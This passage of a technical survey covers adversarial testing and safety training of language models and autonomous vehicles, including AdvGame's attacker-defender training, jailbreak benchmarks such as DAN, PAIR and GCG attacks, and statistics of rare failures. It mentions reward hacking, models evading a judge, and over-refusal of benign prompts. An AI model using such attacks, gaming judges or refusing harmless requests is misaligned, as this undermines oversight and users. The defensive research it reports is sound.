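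The size of the gaps between scores also matters more in training than in test selection. Malik and colleagues include questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Either "red" or "green" would satisfy someone who needs one correct answer, but a model trained on scores that favour "red" may learn to say it every time. Test selection has a milder version of this problem when a judge favours one style of attack.

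### What an error costs

A mistake in filtering affects one test, while a mistake in training can change a model's behaviour on prompts that no judge saw. Christiano and colleagues guarded against individual mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted probability of a preference can then never exceed 95 per cent, which limits how far one surprising label can shift the fitted model.

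But not every mistake harms training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient methods, a type of reinforcement learning that makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable. They prove, in a simplified setting, that a wrong reward for an output the model almost never produces has a negligible effect over a training run of limited length. Giving a mediocre output too low a reward can even help, because it keeps the model from getting stuck producing that output.

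A wide search is much more exposed to the judge's rare mistakes. If a worthless candidate has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly gives it the top score, a search that draws 10,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding it and keeping it. A long enough training run could also come to favour such a candidate, as the spinning-car example showed for DPO.

Shang and colleagues also found that rewarding partly correct answers can hold training back when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. This may help explain why TrajRed's equal-weight progress labels led to fewer completed attacks than labels for final success. However, their proof doesn't apply directly to TrajRed because TrajRed uses DPO.

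When developers train a model on the selected failures, the filter's mistakes become errors in the training data. In the earlier example of a search with few good candidates, the judge kept 140 tests, of which only 45 were effective. In a test set, the other 95 waste a reviewer's time. If those 95 are harmless prompts and developers train the model to refuse all 140, about two-thirds of the examples teach it to refuse harmless requests.

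Errors can matter more in test selection than in training. A missed failure can lead developers to release a dangerous system, which may be much worse than a few bad labels among thousands of training pairs.

### Attacker and defender in one loop

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, combine both uses of preferences in a system called AdvGame. It trains an attacker, which generates adversarial prompts, together with a defender, which is the model they want to make safe. The two are separate language models, and both learn from pairwise judgements. Each round works as follows:

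1. The program picks a request, which may be harmful or benign.
2. The attacker rewrites it in two ways.
3. A judge checks whether each rewrite still asks for the same thing.
4. The defender writes two responses to each faithful rewrite, and the judge picks the better one.
5. The judge compares the winning responses to the two rewrites, which decides the better attack.
6. Both models update on their pairs, using the DPO loss.

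Without the faithfulness check, the attacker could turn a harmful request into an innocent one and win when the defender rightly answered it. An unfaithful rewrite loses to a faithful one whatever the responses, so the check has the same strict priority as SAGE's map rule. If neither rewrite is faithful, the program skips the request.

The attacker's goal depends on the type of request:

| Original request | The defender's winning response | The attacker's winning prompt |
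| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Deflects better | Draws the response that complies more |
| Benign | Complies more | Draws the response that deflects more |

Deflecting means steering the user towards safe, related information, which the judge is instructed to rate above a flat refusal. On a benign request, the attacker therefore looks for an unnecessary refusal or evasion, which is also a failure.

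A simpler design would reverse the defender's preferences, so that whatever is worst for the defender is best for the attacker. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The scores below illustrate the problem for a harmful request. The deflection scores follow the judge's instructions, and the compliance scores are made up for the example:

| Response | Deflection score | Compliance score |
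| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, related information | 9 | 2 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the preferences would reward the attacker for the lowest deflection score, so a gibberish response would count as much as harmful instructions. A prompt that merely confused the defender would be a complete success. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for the highest compliance score, so only the harmful instructions do well. On a benign request, reversing the preferences would again reward gibberish, because it doesn't comply, whereas AdvGame rewards a readable response that avoids the question.

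Reversal can be appropriate, as in Wen and colleagues' system, MAGIC, which gives the attacker the negative of the defender's reward plus a bonus for correct formatting. The defender's reward scores harm and refusal separately. If the defender answers a harmful request with gibberish and the safety classifier treats it as safe, the defender gains points for causing no harm but loses points for failing to refuse. The attacker therefore earns more from a harmful answer than from gibberish.

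Paulus and colleagues report no experiment that changes only this rule. The closest comparison is with Self-RedTeam, an earlier system in which one model plays both attacker and defender, and the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's. A version of AdvGame with a similar training algorithm did better on all four of the main attack benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, for example, attacks succeeded 22.3 per cent of the time against this version and 41.1 per cent against Self-RedTeam. But this version also used separate models, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new rule.

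### AdvGame's results

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, graded the responses to fixed sets of prompts:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
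| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen became much safer and remained almost as useful. The training requests came from another part of WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak is the least independent benchmark. Llama improved on most attacks, but it refused or evaded almost a third of the benign prompts and remained vulnerable to DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to drop its rules. The researchers attribute the refusals to Llama's attacker, which they think covered too few kinds of benign prompt.

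New attacks designed for the trained Qwen model also succeeded less often. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second model keeps refining the prompt, fell from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent. The rate for GCG, which adds optimised strings of characters, fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent, but AdvGame trains on readable text and doesn't target that kind of attack.

The trained attacker can also generate tests for other models. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6 per cent of requests against the original Qwen model, more than PAIR and less than GCG. Against the original Llama model it succeeded on 34.4 per cent, the lowest of the four attacks tested. A request counts as a success if any of the ten attempts works, so a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per attempt would produce a false success on about 18 per cent of requests.

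### Judging responses together or separately

Paulus and colleagues tested their design by changing one part at a time in the Qwen experiment. In one version, the judge scored each response without seeing the other, and the higher-scoring response won. The training loss still used pairs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Answer quality (Arena-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
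| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores responses separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging over recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

The first three numeric columns are attack success rates. Scoring the responses separately made the defender less safe and its answers worse. AdvGame's "pairwise" judge also scores each response from 0 to 10, but it reads both before scoring them, so the experiment isolates the effect of showing the judge both responses. This is a cleaner test than Rainbow Teaming's, which changed the judge as well as the method.

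During training, separate scoring had appeared to work better because its judge gave both models higher rewards. The problem showed up only on the outside benchmarks. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, but frequent ties between separate scores could also have contributed.

The comparison gives a single figure for each version and doesn't measure how much repeated runs would vary. The design choice it tests also mattered less than writing prompts and responses with a running average of recent model versions, since using the latest models instead worsened results more on all three attack benchmarks in the table.

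The advantage was less clear with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several outputs for the same input and reinforces those above the group's average. With GRPO, judging responses together made the defender safer but less useful. Paulus and colleagues also found the method unstable.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, later made GRPO work for the same task by having GPT-4.1 score the attacker's prompt and the defender's response separately. The program normalises each set of scores before adding them, so that a set with little variation still affects the total. Training was stable in all their variants. With a larger attacker than AdvGame's, their Qwen defender had the same attack success rate as AdvGame's on HarmBench (4.7 per cent) and higher rates on WildJailbreak (21.2 per cent) and DAN (24.0 per cent).

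Those figures are less comparable than they look, because Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's results from the original paper and the two teams' evaluations differ. The untrained Qwen model scores 18.8 per cent on HarmBench in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation and 31.6 per cent in Paulus and colleagues'. Neither method made the model much more prone to unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a set that includes benign prompts, Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender answered 93.6 per cent of those prompts, compared with 95.6 per cent for the untrained model in the same evaluation. AdvGame's defender answered 81.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for the untrained model in Paulus and colleagues' evaluation.

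Pairwise judging is not essential for training an attacker and defender together. It helped in AdvGame, which used an open model with 32 billion parameters as its judge. A stronger judge with detailed scoring criteria may gain less from seeing both responses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. A defender can become much safer while training against such an attacker, but engineers who reuse the attacker to generate tests will get many versions of the same test.

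### Differences of kind and degree

AdvGame trains its attacker and defender models with the same judge and the same loss. The judge compares how fully two responses comply with a request, and the result trains the defender if the request is benign and the attacker if it is harmful. A reader can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a pair is meant to improve a model or to expose its faults.

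A training label indicates how a model should behave, while a test label indicates which situation reveals more about one version of a system. A test label can therefore become false when the system changes, and a single response may not be enough to determine it. The label's purpose also determines which option it favors, and AdvGame's gibberish problem shows that reversing a training label doesn't reliably produce a good test label.

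Training and test selection differ by degree in how much of the ranking must be right, because both depend more on the top as they become more selective. The consequences of an error depend on how engineers use the result. The same false positive can waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time or teach a model to refuse a harmless request.

Engineers who want to use the same pairs for both test selection and model training have to store more than the winner of each pair. They also need both prompts and responses, the purpose of the comparison, the version of the system that responded, and a separate judgement of whether either response was acceptable.

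## What a filtered test set can show about safety

Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 scenarios, a judge keeps 50 of them, and the system under test fails 45 of the 50. Someone could cite this result in support of four different claims:

- The system can fail in these ways.
- It fails often.
- It is less safe than another system.
- A later version that passes the same tests is safer.

The 45 failures are enough to show that the system can fail, but the other claims all require information that selection usually discards.

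### Confirming that a failure exists

One genuine failure, however engineers found it, shows that a system can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". The proof holds only if someone confirms the failure without relying on the judge that selected it, because the selected set will include some of that judge's false positives.

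In a simulator, engineers can confirm what caused a failure by replaying the run without the suspected cause. *LAST-V2X* (2026) does this for cars that receive messages from traffic lights and other vehicles. It corrupts or delays the messages in one run, leaves them intact in a matching run, and accepts a scenario only if the car fails in the first run but not the second. It accepted 7 of the first 50 scenarios. In most of the others, the car's software detected or tolerated the fault. After an automated search adjusted the scenarios, it accepted 32. In one of these, the car ran a red light because its signal data had frozen, but it stopped in the matching run.

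*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the tests, another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while simulated sensor noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. One search produced nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so the researchers attributed only the other five to the planner. Those five are enough to show that the planner can fail under that noise.

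### Why the failure rate doesn't carry over

If the 1,000,000 scenarios represent ordinary use and 100 of them would make the system fail, its ordinary failure rate is 0.01 per cent. Its failure rate on the selected set is 90 per cent. A worse judge might have kept 50 scenarios with only 10 failures, giving a rate of 20 per cent for the same system.

The truck's results varied just as widely with the method that chose the sensor noise:

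| How the noise was chosen | Runs | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the noise model | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| A diffusion model trained to produce varied failures | 300 | 3% |

When Warner and colleagues changed only the search's learning rate in adaptive stress testing, the collision rate ranged from 3 to 96 per cent, although the truck's software stayed the same.

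Only the random runs give direct evidence of the ordinary collision rate. There were no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the rate for that one manoeuvre and noise model is probably below 0.15 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

### Importance weighting

An adversarial search can still produce a valid failure rate if engineers know how much more often it picks each scenario than ordinary use would. They then give less weight to the scenarios it favours:

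$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the system fails in scenario $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the probability of that scenario in ordinary use, and $q$ is the probability that the search picks it.

Suppose the 1,000,000 scenarios are equally likely in ordinary use, and 90 of the 100 failures lie in a group of 1,000 risky ones. A search makes 10,000 random draws, half from the risky group and half from the rest:

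| | Risky group | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Failures among them | 90 | 10 |
| Draws | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures drawn | 450 | 0.05 |
| Weight, $p/q$ | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected weighted total | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The system fails in 4.5 per cent of the draws. The weighted totals add up to 1.0, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 0.01 per cent.

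That is the average over many such searches. About 95 per cent of them would draw no failure from the larger group and give an estimate of around 0.009 per cent. The others would draw at least one, and its large weight would raise the estimate to about 0.029 per cent or more. An importance-weighted estimate is therefore often a little low and occasionally much too high. If the search never drew from the larger group, no weighting could recover the ten failures there, so $q$ must be above zero wherever a failure is possible.

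In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), Lipkis and Agogino applied this method at NASA. They point out that ordinary adaptive stress testing "cannot generate valid failure probabilities" because it gives the likelihood of single paths, not of a whole type of failure.

Their example is a small aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far from the runway's centre line. They trained an agent to choose the most likely gusts that would cause a failure, then simulated 10 million landings. At each step, the program used an ordinary random gust 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise shifted a random gust by the amount the agent chose. Because the researchers had designed this mixture, they could calculate $p/q$ for every gust and multiply the ratios to get the weight of a whole landing.

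The example is simple enough that its failure probability can be calculated exactly, as 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Lipkis and Agogino estimated it at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary simulation would need more than a trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure. But the aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so the example tests the mathematics, not a real control system. They also warn that a partly trained agent consistently gives estimates that are too low, and that accuracy tends to fall in longer simulations.

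### Why a pairwise judge can't supply the weights

A candidate enters a test set selected by comparison only if the generator proposes it and it beats whatever is already stored. Its chance of entering depends on its opponents, the order in which they arrive and how consistent the judge is. A Bradley–Terry score gives the chance that a candidate wins a particular comparison, but not the chance that the comparison takes place. If the judge is perfectly consistent, candidates that lose have no chance of selection, and reweighting the selected candidates cannot make up for their absence. For prompts, $p$ is usually unknown too, because nobody knows how often users would write a given prompt.

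Engineers can partly solve this problem by selecting some candidates at random. For example, they could keep every candidate the judge prefers, plus a random 1 in 100 of the rest, and count each randomly selected candidate as 100. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) credits this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related correction to evaluate a model on a deliberately chosen sample of questions. The weighted results estimate the failure rate among all the generated candidates, which matches the rate in ordinary use only if the generator imitates ordinary use.

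A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so these probabilities can be computed for its responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each harmful response by $p/q$. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead, and devote more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem likely to turn harmful.

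Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, and they found that an innocent rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimating the risk across many prompts also requires knowing how likely each prompt is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this for small models by specifying the input distribution themselves. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search over inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest outputs, and the estimate then falls to zero.

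### Comparing two systems

Suppose systems A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 scenarios, and their failures are independent, so they share about 10. If engineers keep only the 100 scenarios that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails about 10. If they keep B's failures instead, the result is reversed. Two equally safe systems can therefore look very different depending on which one the search targeted.

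Pooling both sets of failures gives 190 scenarios, and A and B each fail 53 per cent of them. This compares A and B fairly, but an equally safe third system would fail only 10 per cent and appear much safer than either.

Real systems tend to have difficulty with the same scenarios, so the bias is usually smaller. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured it on four language benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary and removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representations. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

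Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On one benchmark, most models had scored between 80 and 90 per cent, but after filtering with the strongest adversary none scored above 45 per cent. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Nearly every model fell several places when the adversary shared its pretrained base, and none rose. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers.

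Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models in a panel can answer. Whether one model solves a question affects its selection only when the number of other models that solve it is exactly at the threshold. The question then stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it. Li proves from this that a model's own effect on the selection can never raise its score on the remaining questions, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers it used to select them.

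On a coding benchmark, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points with a panel of 8 members and by 0.39 points with a panel of 96. An adversarial search against one system is like a panel of one, where the effect is largest.

Scoring models on new answers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Li scored models on their answers to a differently worded version of the same tasks, the penalty for members of an eight-model panel fell from 4.05 to 1.24 points. The bias also affected models outside the panel. When four of the eight members came from one model family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

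Filtering doesn't always change a ranking, at least when the filter doesn't select for one system's failures. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) used such a filter to remove 43 per cent of a general-knowledge benchmark, mainly questions that were too easy or that models had probably seen in training, and the order of the models hardly changed.

A fair comparison also needs an equal number of attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that compared a method allowed 392 attempts per request with one allowed a single attempt. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Angell and colleagues found that the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first,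 but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

The judge's error rates can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet it reports failure rates of 60 and 46 per cent. This happens if it catches 90 per cent of the first system's failures with a false alarm rate of 30 per cent, and 76 per cent of the second's with a false alarm rate of 16 per cent. Engineers therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each system.

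The simplest fair way to compare two systems is to choose one set of tests before running either. If the tests have to be adversarial, engineers can search against each system separately with the same generator and budget, then compare how many distinct, confirmed failures each search finds.

### Checking a repair

After a repair, the system will nearly always do better on the tests that exposed its old failures, but part of the improvement may have nothing to do with the repair. Suppose a language model fails each prompt in a set 20 per cent of the time. Engineers try each prompt once and keep the ones the model fails, so the recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100 per cent. If they run the same prompts again on the unchanged model, the failure rate falls to about 20 per cent. To measure the effect of a repair on old tests, they have to run those tests again on both the old version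 and the new one.

Even a properly measured improvement covers only the weaknesses of the old version. The repeated Rainbow Teaming search, for example, found new prompts that succeeded against the retrained model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk at OpenAI, where models trained on a limited set of attacks can quickly overfit to them and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. OpenAI therefore keeps training stronger attackers as its models improve.

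Two new tests are useful after a repair. Testing the repaired system on new candidates from the same generator, at the generator's original settings, shows whether the failure rate fell under those conditions. Running a new adaptive search against the repaired system shows whether other weaknesses remain or have appeared.

The new search should also use a different judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that when training against a judge seems to eliminate bad behaviour, the model may have learned to behave badly in ways the judge can't detect. It recommends checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it.

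A test set made up entirely of old failures can't show what a repair has broken. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) therefore tests its repair on scenarios where the original driving policy was safe as well as those where it was unsafe. The repair fixed 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, and the policy remained safe in 1,451 of the 1,464 safe ones.

The repair fixed 117 failures and caused 13 new ones, but safe scenarios are far more common on the road than in this test set. If the same rates applied to 1,000,000 scenarios of which 100 were unsafe, the repair would fix about 48 failures and cause nearly 8,900 new ones. The rates on the road would probably be different, because the test set includes many unusually hazardous scenarios. Engineers need a large sample of ordinary driving to measure those rates.

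### Failures that never reach the set

A test set can't contain failures that the judge misses or that the generator never produces. It also leaves out candidates that happened to pass when the system first ran them. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B each of 5,694 prompts five times, and 4,923 of the prompts drew no unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 drew at least one unsafe response. Some of these may be judge errors, since a hand check of 200 responses confirmed 81 per cent of the judge's failure labels.

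In both runs, 7.5 per cent of all responses were unsafe. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the model's average failure rate on the benchmark, but not to show that a particular prompt was safe.

Engineers can estimate how much a generator has left to find. *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed. The probability that the next generated test reveals a new type of failure is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests generated so far. If 20 types of failure have each appeared only once in 10,000 generated tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 0.2 per cent.

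This calculation has to use the candidates from before selection, because a filter that removes near-copies makes almost every type appear to occur only once, and the estimate would be far too high. An adaptive search also breaks the assumption that each candidate comes from the same distribution. Even a correct estimate covers only what this generator can produce and this judge can recognise.

### What a test report should state

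A reader needs five facts to interpret a selected test set. For the example at the start of this section, they might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates generated | 1,000,000, sampled from a model of ordinary traffic |
| Selection rule | Discard impossible scenarios, then keep the 50 that win the most comparisons on danger |
| Judge | A named language model and version, with its instructions; both orders tested; ties allowed |
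| Confirmed share | 45 of 50, confirmed by replaying the run and by human review |
| Discarded sample checked | 1,000 chosen at random, with no failures |

The report also has to name which version of the system the search targeted. Li recommends stating whether any of the compared systems, or a close relative of one, helped select the tests, and keeping the result for each item so that others can repeat the analysis.

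These facts give a range for the failure rate. The rate is at least 0.0045 per cent, because 45 of the 1,000,000 scenarios are confirmed failures. A random sample of 1,000 discards contained no failures, so at 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.3 per cent of the discards are failures. The true rate of 0.01 per cent lies between the two. The range is wide because the discards contain only 55 failures, and a random sample of 1,000 would include one only about 5 per cent of the time. A larger sample of discards would narrow the range. If the candidates had come from an adversarial generator instead of a model of ordinary traffic, the range would describe only that generator's output.
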